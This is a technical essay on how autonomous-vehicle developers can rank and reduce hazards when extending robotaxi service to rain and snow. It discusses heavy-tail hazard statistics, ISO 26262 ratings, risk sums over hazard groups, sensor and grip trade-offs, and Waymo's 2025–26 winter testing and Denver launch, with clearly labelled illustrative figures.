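Fixing each entry on a hazard list, and adding new ones as the fleet finds them, can fail to make a vehicle much safer if there are many types of hazard and each is rare. Koopman (2018) showed this with simple arithmetic in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. Suppose a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so that testers see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are only 100 types of surprise, each comes up about ten times, and fixing them all will, with luck, leave the vehicle free of them. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises will be different, but they will cover only about 1 percent of the types. Fixing them all perfectly raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

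A heavy tail consists of many very rare types that together add up to a substantial risk. Koopman's two cases have the same crash rate, but the Good–Turing estimate distinguishes them. With 100 types, hardly any would occur exactly once among 1,000 surprises, and the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their type, and the estimate would be 99 percent. A developer therefore does not have to assume in advance whether the tail is heavy, because the count of types that occur once gives a fair indication, provided the classification into types is sound and the surprises are independent.

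By this measure the hypothetical fleet's 3 percent is encouraging. If engineers fixed every type on record and every fix worked, they would prevent about 97 percent of the events the fleet would otherwise meet. Koopman's argument applies to the remaining 3 percent. If those events are spread over thousands of types, more driving and fixing will hardly reduce them, and the early progress will have been a poor guide to later progress.

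At Koopman's rate of one surprise per million miles, the fleet would meet about 50 surprises in its 50 million miles over five years. Even in the favourable case of only 100 types of surprise, about 61 would not have appeared by the end. Perfectly fixing the others would raise the distance between surprises only from 1 million to about 1.65 million miles. A fleet of this size cannot rely on its own experience to find its rare hazards, which is a good reason to use recordings of other people's driving.

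Koopman's argument poses a difficulty for ISO 21448, whose process depends on finding unknown hazards until few enough remain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of them may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that vehicles must be robust to unforeseen situations and able to recognize when they are in one.

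Much of the industry replies that a capable enough system does not need to meet each type separately. Tech Brew (2026) reported the argument that end-to-end models, in which a single trained network goes from sensor data to driving decisions, can reason through scenarios they have never encountered. Mobileye, itself a developer, concedes part of Koopman's point in *Diagnosing the long tail*. It finds that simply collecting more data brings diminishing returns on rare cases, and proposes training aimed at the system's particular weaknesses. Czarnecki's approach aims for broad categories of hazard and systems that can handle representative cases within them, which is compatible with both views.

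The disagreement is about how many mechanisms cause the hazard types. If 100,000 rare types arise from 50 underlying weaknesses, fixing one weakness also removes thousands of types that nobody has seen, and Koopman's unfavourable case comes to resemble the favourable one. In heavy rain, for example, a rule that keeps the vehicle slow enough to stop within the distance it can currently see protects against a stopped car, a fallen tree, lost cargo and a person in the road, without the vehicle having to recognise any of them.

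Other rare types share no such mechanism. Koopman gives the case of a person standing beside a stop sign with a hand on its pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then proceed. If it is a construction worker's hand-held sign, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns it round. Each element of the scene is ordinary, but the combination is unusual. Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably repairs end-to-end systems, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman adds that machine learning tends to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations, so a vehicle may not slow down or ask for help when it should.

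A developer who relies on general capability can test it before release. Engineers set aside some types from the hazard list, keep them out of the training data and design discussions, and then see how the vehicle handles them. If it handles most of them, that is evidence that it would also handle some of the types missing from the list. The flooded dip that looks like wet asphalt would be a good type to withhold, because the rule about stopping distance doesn't help a vehicle that sees the road clearly but mistakes the water for wet asphalt.

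## Grouping hazards and ranking them by risk

A hazard list for heavy rain can run to several hundred entries. A developer cannot assign money to them one at a time, because each measure it buys, such as a new radar, better tyres or a flood map, affects many entries at once. Most entries are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequencies separately. Dividing hazards more finely can also distort a ranking of single entries, as it does the Good–Turing estimate, because each part may fall below the cut-off although the danger on the road is the same. Grouping helps with these problems, but the choice of groups affects which danger looks largest.

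### Four ways to group

Grouping hazards by physical cause comes naturally to engineers. The rain hazards fall into reduced grip, degraded sensing, flood water, and changed behaviour of other drivers, who may brake abruptly or drive very slowly in the fast lane. Each cause involves different physics and often a different engineering team. But many crashes have two causes. If a car detects a stopped lorry late and then cannot brake hard enough on the wet road, the crash belongs under both sensing and grip.

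Crash researchers usually group crashes by type of conflict. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, sorted about 5.9 million American crashes into 37 types for NHTSA, according to how the vehicles were moving and what made the crash imminent, to establish which safety problems deserved attention first. The ranking depended on the measure. The most frequent type, striking a stopped vehicle ahead, accounted for 975,000 crashes a year and 240,000 lost years of healthy life. Loss of control without a prior manoeuvre accounted for only 529,000 crashes but 478,000 lost years. Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, arranged 36 types into nine groups: control loss, road departure, animal, pedestrian, cyclist, lane change, opposite direction, rear-end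 and crossing paths. These groups cover 94 percent of fatal crashes involving light vehicles and 89 percent of those that police reported.

The great advantage of conflict types is that national statistics already exist for them. Those statistics describe human drivers, though, and may not all carry over to automated vehicles. According to the AAA Foundation, bad weather or slippery roads accompanied 21 percent of American crashes but only 15.6 percent of deaths, or roughly 4.4 deaths per thousand crashes, against 6.3 in other conditions. The rate is probably lower partly because people slow down, so a fleet that kept up its dry-weather speed could not count on the same benefit. The nine groups also have no obvious place for a car that drives into deep water.

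Researchers in PEGASUS, a German project on highway automation, sorted the driving scene into layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined the scheme and extended it to cities. Layer 1 is the road with its markings and signs, layer 2 is the structures beside it, and layer 3 is temporary changes to either. Layer 4 holds everything that moves or could move. Layer 5 covers light and weather, including a wet road surface, and layer 6 covers digital information, such as the current state of a traffic light. A roadside tree is in layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies across the lane.

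The model deliberately leaves out tyre grip and blocked views because both depend on the vehicle; friction, for example, depends on the tyre as well as the road. Grip and blocked views are among the factors that affect a car most in heavy rain, so the layers are a poor basis for ranking its hazards. Scholtes and colleagues also state that the layer numbers do not indicate importance. The layers work better as a check on completeness. If a list of rain hazards has forty entries from layer 5 and none from layer 3, whoever wrote it has probably forgotten temporary lane closures.

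Grouping hazards by remedy puts together those that one measure would reduce. NHTSA has done this for driver assistance, assigning crashes to five groups of collision-avoidance technology. For automated functions, Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau, in *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, matched each function to the crashes it might address by location, pre-crash type, driving conditions, speed and the driver's condition. These groups correspond most closely to the items a developer would fund, but they overlap. Slowing down in rain helps against both poor grip and poor visibility, so adding up the harm in the remedy groups gives more than the actual total. A developer should therefore rank hazards by cause or conflict, and sort them by remedy once there are candidate measures to compare.

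### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Under any of these schemes, the members of a group are scenarios, which engineers describe at three levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes one example at all three. The functional scenario is in words: a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. The logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of numbers for lane width, curve radius and the positions of the vehicles, plus the condition that the truck is ahead. Engineers can also specify a probability distribution for each range and correlations between ranges. The concrete scenario has a single value for each parameter. Only concrete scenarios can become test cases, after engineers add the behaviour they expect from the vehicle.

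A single functional scenario on the hazard list can cover both uneventful stops and potentially fatal crashes. For the hypothetical fleet, one such scenario might be "the vehicle approaches a stopped car hidden by spray on a wet freeway". In one concrete version (all values invented), the vehicle is travelling at 55 mph, can see the stopped car from 80 metres, starts braking after half a second, and can decelerate at 4 m/s² on the wet road. It needs 88 metres to stop, so it hits the car at about 18 mph. With everything else unchanged, it would hit the car at about 40 mph if it were travelling at 65 mph, and would stop in time at 50 mph.

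Ranking has to work with functional scenarios, because there is no end to the concrete ones and each has almost no probability of its own. The figure for the group still depends on what happens inside it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) calls for an exposure *e* for each functional scenario and a probability p(x) for each concrete scenario *x* within it. An engineer who estimates by simulation the chance c(x) that *x* ends in a crash can then calculate

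crash rate = e × Σ p(x) c(x)

If p(x) comes from dry-weather driving, the rate will be wrong for rain even if every simulation is perfect.

### Ratings designed for a car with a driver

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation for severity (0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3), where a high controllability score means that the people involved could hardly prevent the harm. They then add the scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, which has the strictest requirements for design and testing. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, as long as no score is zero, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any failure, uses the same three aspects to decide how much evidence a developer needs, but it doesn't assign an ASIL.

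Adding scores is reasonable because one point stands for roughly a factor of ten, as de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, so the sum behaves like the logarithm of the risk. However, the result is coarse and depends on who does the scoring. They cite an experiment by Khastgir and others in which experts' ratings proved unreliable. The result also depends on how driving situations are grouped. For example, a brake fault in heavy rain might score 3 on every aspect, for a total of 9 and ASIL C. If the analyst splits heavy rain into ten kinds of storm, each a tenth as common, every entry drops to an exposure of 2 and the fault becomes ASIL B, although the car is no safer.

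Controllability mostly measures whether a driver would catch the error. A robotaxi has no driver, and its passengers cannot brake. Other road users can still react, and the standard includes their reactions, but a following driver has less room to react in heavy rain. If the analyst gives nearly every hazard the top score, controllability no longer helps distinguish between hazards.

Removing the driver can also reverse the order of the hazards. De Gelder and colleagues simulated an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, in three situations from 63 hours of recorded driving. They defined controllability as the chance of injury with a backup driver divided by the chance without one. Multiplying their exposure and severity figures gives the risk with nobody to take over:

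| Situation | Encounters per hour | Injuries per hour, with backup driver | Injuries per hour, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | about the same |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.6 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Cut-ins were the riskiest of the three hazards with a driver, because they happen too fast for a person to help, but the least risky without one. This simple system was not designed to drive alone, so the absolute figures are of little use for judging robotaxis. But a company that reuses a hazard ranking from its driver-assistance products for driverless vehicles may be working on the wrong problem first.

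Exposure is also hard to rate because, as Warg, Johansson and colleagues point out in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), an ADS partly determines which situations it meets. A system that treats braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable will plan ahead and rarely need more than 4 m/s². If its developer uses human driving data to estimate how often hard braking is needed, the exposure rating will describe human drivers rather than the system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the same objection to the figures in the cruise-control study, which came from people driving a prescribed route.

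Warg and colleagues propose deriving top-level safety requirements from outcomes instead of a list of situations. They divide all possible incidents into non-overlapping types, such as "collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h", and set a maximum frequency for each severity class. The combined frequency of the incident types in a class must stay within that maximum. Because the types cover every possible incident, the requirements are complete, which no list of situations can achieve. However, the requirements do not show whether to invest in tyres or radar, so a developer extending the operational design domain still needs to identify the hazards behind each outcome.

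### Adding up the risk of a domain

If ratings are too coarse, the alternative is to estimate actual rates and harms, as the formula for residual risk does for a single hazard. Smart, Stetson and Jesudesan (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs*, treat the risk of an operational design domain as the sum of the risks of its component scenarios. With scenarios in groups *g*,

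risk of the domain = Σ λ<sub>g</sub> × h<sub>g</sub>

where λ<sub>g</sub> is the rate of harmful events in the group and h<sub>g</sub> the average harm of each. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) integrates over all scenarios in the domain, which is the same calculation in finer detail.

The hypothetical fleet's engineers group their rain hazards by cause. All the figures are invented, and the dollar values are meant to cover deaths and injuries as well as damage:

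| Hazard group | Crashes per million miles | Average harm per crash | Expected harm per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced grip | 0.40 | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Degraded sensing | 0.30 | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Flood water | 0.05 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Changed behaviour of other drivers | 0.20 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | 0.95 | | $400,000 |

Over 50 million miles, the expected harm is $20 million from about 47 crashes. Flood water accounts for a quarter of the harm but only one in 19 crashes, so a developer who ranked hazards by crash count would put it last.

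Engineers need to estimate the rates differently for brief and for lasting conditions, a distinction that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) draws. A flooded dip is a brief encounter, so its rate is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of a crash at each. Five flooded dips per million miles and a 1 percent chance of driving into one give the 0.05 in the table. Spray that degrades the sensors can last for an hour, and counting "encounters" with it makes little sense. Here engineers multiply the share of miles in that state by the crash rate during it. If spray degrades the sensors on 15 percent of the miles, with 2 crashes per million such miles, the rate is 0.30. (These components are invented too.)

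The smallest rate is also the hardest to establish. At 0.05 crashes per million miles, the fleet would have on average one flood crash every 20 million miles, or one every two years. If the true rate were 0.10, flood water would be by far the worst group, at $200,000, and this might not become clear until long after release. Outside data are of limited help because, as *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* notes, occurrence rates for weather and road conditions vary between countries and are often not public.

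### The same hazards sorted by conflict

Suppose the four groups contain seven hazards, with the harm divided as follows (again invented, per million miles):

| Hazard | Cause | Type of conflict | Crashes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides into a vehicle ahead | Grip | Rear-end | 0.25 | $60,000 |
| Spins or leaves the road | Grip | Control loss or road departure | 0.15 | $60,000 |
| Sees a stopped vehicle too late | Sensing | Rear-end | 0.20 | $90,000 |
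| Misses a vehicle alongside | Sensing | Lane change | 0.10 | $30,000 |
| Drives into flood water | Flood water | None of the nine groups | 0.05 | $100,000 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes abruptly | Other drivers | Rear-end | 0.10 | $30,000 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | Other drivers | Lane change | 0.10 | $30,000 |

If the hazards are grouped by cause, grip and sensing tie for first, and the developer would probably start by pricing tyres and sensors. Grouping them by conflict puts rear-end crashes first, with $180,000, or 45 percent of the total. Flood water moves up to second, and control loss and lane changes follow with $60,000 each. The rear-end crashes have three different causes, so no single improvement to the tyres or sensors would deal with all of them, but a longer following distance might help with each.

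Sorting hazards by conflict draws attention to how the vehicle drives, while sorting them by cause draws attention to what it can sense and how well it can brake. Neither order is more correct than the other. Once every hazard is labeled with both its conflict and its cause, sorting twice takes minutes, so a reviewer should be wary of a developer who shows only one order.

### Where the sum can mislead

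Rain, darkness and roadworks are not independent, and neither are rain and stopped cars. Suppose 30 percent of the fleet's rainy miles are at night and 5 percent pass roadworks. If road crews work mostly after dark, and 12 percent of the rainy night miles pass roadworks, then 3.6 percent of rainy miles are both at night and past roadworks, compared with the 1.5 percent found by multiplying 30 percent by 5 percent.

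When de Gelder and colleagues limited a simulated car's braking to 3 m/s², as a slippery road might, the risk rose about fifty-fold in the situation where the vehicle ahead brakes, but stayed in the same order of magnitude for cut-ins. A developer therefore cannot estimate the risk in rain by applying one multiplier to the dry-road risk. They also found that encounters did not arrive at a constant average rate, probably because the rate varies with the road, the driver and the time of day. It is safer to estimate the crash rate separately for each important combination of conditions and weight it by the miles driven in that combination. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) takes a step in this direction by extending a model of fatal accidents from a single operating condition to several.

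Overlapping groups cause an error in the other direction. For two groups A and B, the combined risk is

risk(A or B) = risk(A) + risk(B) − risk(A and B)

so plain addition gives an upper limit. If $30,000 of the harm under reduced grip came from the same crashes as $30,000 under degraded sensing, the fleet's total would be $370,000. An overestimate does little damage when the question is whether to release the vehicle. It matters more when the developer compares measures, because better tyres and better sensors would both get credit for preventing the same crashes. The usual cure is a fixed rule for assigning each crash to one group, such as the earliest cause in the sequence.

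Broad groups can also conceal a rare, severe hazard. An analyst could reasonably have combined flood water with reduced grip under "water on the road". The merged group would have 0.45 crashes per million miles, at an average of about $489,000 each, and neither figure would show that one crash in nine costs $2 million. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* guards against this by setting, for each level of severity, a maximum rate that no functional scenario may exceed. A scenario with too many deaths therefore fails however mild its average crash. But an analyst can get under that limit by splitting the scenario in two, so the developer also needs a limit on the total.

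A total risk that meets its limits may still be unacceptable because of who suffers the harm. Warg and colleagues describe a system that stays within its overall budget for deaths, but all the deaths are children, because children are harder to avoid than adults. In the rain, people standing beside broken-down cars could be such a group. A developer should check who the expected victims are before accepting the total risk.

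The groups affect one another, so a measure that reduces one risk may increase another. Warg and colleagues describe an automatic emergency brake with a pedestrian in front of the car and a heavy truck close behind, where braking and not braking may both cause a collision. They argue that an ADS has more freedom because it can avoid this dilemma by slowing down earlier. It has less freedom on a wet freeway, where a car moving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic becomes an obstacle. If a more cautious perception setting halved the hypothetical fleet's harm from degraded sensing, it would save $60,000 per million miles. If the extra braking also raised the harm involving other drivers by half, or $30,000, the net saving would be $30,000. A developer who recalculated only the sensing row would overstate the saving by a factor of two.

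## Engineering the vehicle for new conditions

Once a developer has ranked its hazards, it can price the measures that would reduce them. For crashes with something ahead, the stopping-distance condition, v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R, shows what most of the money buys. Better or cleaner sensors increase R, the distance at which the vehicle detects an obstacle. Better tyres increase the deceleration a, and faster computers and brakes shorten the delay t. In the invented example of a stopped car behind spray, the vehicle sees 80 metres ahead, starts braking after half a second and slows at 4 m/s². It can stop in time from at most 52 mph. Improving these figures (again invented) raises that speed:

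| Improvement | Highest speed from which the vehicle stops in time |
|---|---|
| None | 52 mph |
| Braking starts after 0.25 seconds | 54 mph |
| Tyres allow 5 m/s² | 58 mph |
| Sensors reach 100 metres | 59 mph |
| All three | 68 mph |

If traffic moves at 65 mph, no single improvement lets the vehicle keep up safely. Better tyres and longer-range sensors together are just enough, so the developer has to buy at least those two or accept a vehicle that drives more slowly than the traffic.

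Whether a measure is affordable depends heavily on fleet size, because some costs fall once and others on every vehicle. Suppose some software costs $5 million to develop and a heated lens costs $1,000 per vehicle (invented prices). For a fleet of 60, the software costs about $83,000 per vehicle. For a fleet of 20,000, it costs $250 per vehicle, while the bill for the lenses has grown from $60,000 to $20 million. The main measures divide roughly like this:

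| Measure | One-time cost | Cost on every vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| More or better sensors | Design, and software to combine the readings | Sensors, wiring, calibration, repairs |
| Cleaning and heating | Design and testing | Wipers, pumps, heaters, fluid, electricity |
| Grip estimation and speed adaptation | Software and track tests | Little, apart from winter tyres |
| Training data | Test drives, labelling, computing | None |
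| Simulation | Building and checking the models | None |
| Redundant computing, braking and steering | Design and safety analysis | The duplicate units, their wiring and upkeep |

Some of the one-time costs recur. The developer has to rerun the simulations for each major software release, and a new generation of sensors may make part of the old training data obsolete.

### Sensors, and keeping them clear

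Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses. A camera can read signs, colours and lane paint, but it needs outside light and a clean lens. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't matter, but raindrops and snowflakes reflect the laser. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog fairly well and measure speed directly, but its picture is coarse and it cannot see paint. For a worked example, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, assumed that each sensor keeps the following share of its clear-day performance:

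| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

These values are engineering assumptions, not measurements, though their order is plausible. Radar degrades least, but under the same assumptions it scores only 0.30 for recognising what kind of object it has found, against 0.90 for a camera. In a downpour, a vehicle that depends on radar may detect something ahead but be unable to tell a stopped car from a metal plate on the road.

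Rain also degrades all three sensors at the same time, so their failures are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor misses a stopped car in one encounter in ten. If the misses were independent, all three would miss it in one encounter in a thousand. But if one encounter in fifty involves spray so thick that no sensor can detect the car, the combined rate is at least one in fifty, twenty times as high. A developer should therefore measure how often the sensors fail together, because this can't be calculated from their separate failure rates.

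Adding sensors to prevent crashes can also produce more false alarms. Falling snow adds false objects to lidar readings, and car exhaust condensing in cold air can do the same, as Bill AlaskaNews noted in *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026). On a wet freeway, a vehicle that brakes for a false object may cause a rear-end crash.

Better hardware does not always require more sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Electrek, while the fifth generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo (2026) says it needs fewer cameras because the new 17-megapixel ones are sharper, and that its redesigned lidar works better through heavy spray on freeways. That would directly help the hypothetical fleet with the stopped car, but Waymo gives no detection ranges or error rates for spray, so outsiders cannot assign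 a value to R in the formula.

Every vehicle needs its own sensors, and these have become cheaper. Waymo attributes the savings to its own chips, fewer cameras, and lower lidar and radar prices across the industry. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid estimated that the new system costs about half as much as the old one, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). Abuelsamid put a complete Ojai, the electric van that carries the new system, at $60,000 to $70,000, and the older Jaguar at $140,000 to $150,000. Waymo doesn't publish its costs, but if these estimates are right, the savings on 10,000 vehicles would be about $800 million, which would pay for a lot of one-time engineering.

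Sensor cleaning and heating determine how long a vehicle can keep driving in bad weather. Without them, a camera that works well at the start of a snowstorm may be useless twenty minutes later, and the vehicle has to pull over. Waymo's vehicles have heaters and small wipers for their sensors, and SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* reported that the next system would have stronger heating. This equipment adds hazards to the analysis, such as a frozen washer nozzle. Heaters also use battery power in electric vehicles, whose range the cold has already reduced, so a fleet may need more vehicles or chargers to make the same number of trips in winter.

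### Estimating grip and choosing a speed

A vehicle has to estimate the deceleration that the road allows, and a wrong estimate can cancel the benefit of good sensors. Suppose the vehicle from the first table assumes 4 m/s² when the wet road allows only 3 m/s². It drives at 52 mph, detects the stopped car at 80 metres as designed, and hits it at about 26 mph. With the right estimate it would have driven at 46 mph and stopped. (These figures are invented too.)

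Waymo's cars estimate grip by measuring traction under each wheel and by using software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When they detect less traction, they reduce speed, acceleration and braking. The wheel measurements cover only the surface the car is already on, and they reveal little about the maximum grip during gentle driving, which uses little of it. Cameras and lidar can look ahead, but Frances Zhu, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, told Denver's Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors".

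Waymo's vehicles warn one another about slippery spots. The warnings help the vehicles that come later but not the one that finds the spot, and they work best where the fleet is dense enough to revisit a street often. They should work better for ice that lasts all morning than for a film of water that drains in ten minutes.

Speed adaptation is probably the cheapest way to extend the range of operating conditions, since it is mostly software and protects against many hazards at once. Slowing to 46 mph on a city arterial adds a minute or two to a trip, but on a freeway where traffic still moves at 65 mph it makes the robotaxi an obstacle. The hypothetical fleet can rely on slowing down only where other drivers slow down too, which has to be determined from traffic data.

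### Data, simulation and duplicate hardware

Driving software also needs examples of the new conditions. According to SlashGear, Koopman told the Verge that partly covered signs and lane markings could be hard for robotaxis to interpret unless developers had trained the systems on them. The flooded dip that looks like wet asphalt could also be hard to interpret without such training. Once the company has the data, every vehicle can use the resulting software at no extra cost.

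The main difficulty is the time spent waiting for the right weather. Even if a company hires more test drivers, a mild winter may delay a snow programme by a year. Heavy rain is easier to find, but a test fleet may wait months for a few examples of violent rain on a fast road with a stopped car ahead.

Simulation fills some of that gap. Engineers can take one recorded storm and vary the speeds, distances and traffic thousands of times, in any season. But if nobody has measured how a lidar responds to spray from a lorry at 65 mph, the simulation relies on the engineers' guess. The developer therefore still has to pay for enough real measurements to check the model, and collecting them depends on the weather.

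Redundant hardware keeps the vehicle controllable after a component fails. A robotaxi whose main brake system fails on a quiet street might roll safely to a stop. On a wet freeway it has to keep steering, slow down under control and reach the shoulder while lorries pass at speed. Extending service to faster roads may therefore require better backup steering, braking and computing, even though rain does not change these parts. Ferreira and Fallahi's model vehicle has two computers, two communication paths, two power supplies and four steering and braking units. With the illustrative price weights they chose, these parts make up more than half of the vehicle's hardware cost. People who discuss robotaxi costs usually concentrate on sensors and may be overlooking a larger expense.

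A second computer protects the vehicle if the first one fails, but if both run the same software, both will misclassify a flooded dip as wet asphalt. The developer would reduce that hazard more by spending the money on data.

### Waymo's snow programme

Snow is a good case to study because Waymo has worked on it for years and has not finished. Its cold-weather testing goes back to 2012, according to Waymo (2017). *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes the company's four-step method for snow.

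Waymo describes snow as ranging from a light dusting to a whiteout, on roads that may have slush, tyre tracks, ice patches or banks of ploughed snow along the sides. Its vehicles had by then driven tens of thousands of miles in such conditions, equal to less than 0.1 percent of the more than 100 million miles the company had driven without a driver, almost all of them in mild climates.

The next step is to design solutions that work in all locations. Waymo wants a single system for foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver, so it adds better inputs and more training to its existing models instead of building a separate system for snow. If this works, each new snowy city costs much less than the first. However, a change made for snow could alter the vehicle's behaviour in rain or on dry roads, so engineers have to repeat tests that the system has already passed.

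Waymo then validates the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On closed courses it makes vehicles lose traction on ice, which would be dangerous in traffic. In simulation it has recreated the previous winter's rare snowfall in New Orleans. Finally, it expands service, with guidelines on when vehicles may run based on local conditions. The account describes this method but gives no snow depth, snowfall rate or acceptable crash rate, so outsiders cannot tell how close Waymo is to completing it.

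Waymo collected data in several cities in the winter of 2025–26. It began driving in Minneapolis on 20 November 2025 with a mix of Jaguars and its new vans, after tests in heavier snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, California's Sierra Nevada and upstate New York (Waymo, 2025). In March 2026 it released footage from six locations. The Philadelphia street shown was freshly ploughed and lightly dusted, while vehicles in New York, Denver and Detroit met harder conditions, according to *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026). In April Waymo returned to the Sierra Nevada to test its newest system on snowy streets in Truckee with a safety driver at the wheel (*Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, KUNR, 2026).

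Denver, the snowy city closest to opening, had a warm and dry winter. Waymo told Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, that whatever one vehicle learned elsewhere would benefit the whole fleet. That is probably right for how falling snow appears in lidar data or how slush affects handling. It is less convincing for local matters, such as which streets a city ploughs first and where the ploughs leave the snow. Waymo told Hunt that it was learning how each city responds to snow. It was also adjusting charging for the cold and working out where to drop riders when a snowbank blocks the kerb.

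Zeekr, a Chinese brand, builds the Ojai van, and Waymo fits the sensors in Arizona. Waymo announced in February 2026 that its sixth-generation system would start running without anyone at the wheel, and the Ojai began carrying public riders in May. Waymo's older Jaguars do not have the new sensors, so extending service to snow involves replacing vehicles as well as updating software.

Despite the mild winter, Waymo told Fish that it was still on track to open in Denver later in 2026. In July it promised driverless rides "in a matter of weeks" (Metzger, 2026, *No-mo drivers*), and public rides started on 1 September. The service began with dozens of Ojais in 60 square miles of the city, excluding the airport (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). At a later briefing, city officials described a fleet of 60 vehicles and four minor crashes, none of them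 Waymo's fault (Denver7, *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*). Those crashes are weak evidence about winter driving, since the service opened in late summer.

Waymo began service in snowy cities before it had finished validating its vehicles for winter weather. On 23 November 2026 it was still testing them in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company validates the system there with trained people behind the wheel, and it plans to limit or pause rides when the weather goes beyond what it has validated. This order makes commercial sense because Waymo can earn money and learn the streets in the dry months, and its fleet is already in place to collect local data when snow comes. The drawback is that service may stop for days when people most want a ride.

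No public official had to judge whether the vehicles were ready for a Denver winter. Denver7 reported that Colorado's utilities commission licenses the service as a luxury limousine operation and that Waymo ticked a box to certify that the technology was safe. Scott Moura, a Berkeley professor who thinks Waymo's record on pedestrians and cyclists is promising, said "We'll see" when KUNC asked whether it would be as safe in Denver's bad weather (*Waymo has arrived in Denver*, 2026).

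On 5 November 2026 Waymo announced tests in Alaska, with closed-course work and data collection in heavy snowfall. Governor Mike Dunleavy said the tests would be in Fairbanks and use the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5. A Waymo spokesman said a specialist would sit at the wheel, according to RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026). Herbert (2026), in *But can it swing through a coffee hut?*, reported that residents and officials had little notice before the cars appeared.

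Fairbanks has snow on the ground for about half the year, and on the shortest day the sun is up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Engineers can therefore test vehicles in darkness, on ice and with lane lines buried, without waiting for a storm. Fairbanks gets about five feet of snow in an average winter, less than the eight or so in Buffalo, where Waymo tested in 2023–24. Fairbanks also has ice fog, which forms when car exhaust freezes at about 30 below, though it now averages only about six days a year. A fleet bound for Denver or Detroit has little need to handle ice fog, but it may benefit considerably from testing on months of continuous snow cover.

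Outside experts mostly expect automated vehicles to become able to handle winter driving. Steven Waslander, a University of Toronto professor who studies winter driving, said in February 2026 that no commercial driverless service operated in winter conditions or freezing rain, but that many of those conditions looked manageable. Experts consulted for *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) thought Waymo would need more training data and time. Waymo's safety data to June 2026 include no driving in snow, so the evidence for driverless operation in snow still comes from supervised driving, closed courses and simulation.

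### Cameras alone, or one condition at a time

Tesla uses only cameras, betting that cheaper vehicles will make large fleets affordable, while Waymo pays for three kinds of sensor. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described this difference when both companies were bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area. The usual argument for cameras is that people drive by sight, even in snow. A camera-only fleet also avoids false lidar returns from snow and exhaust.

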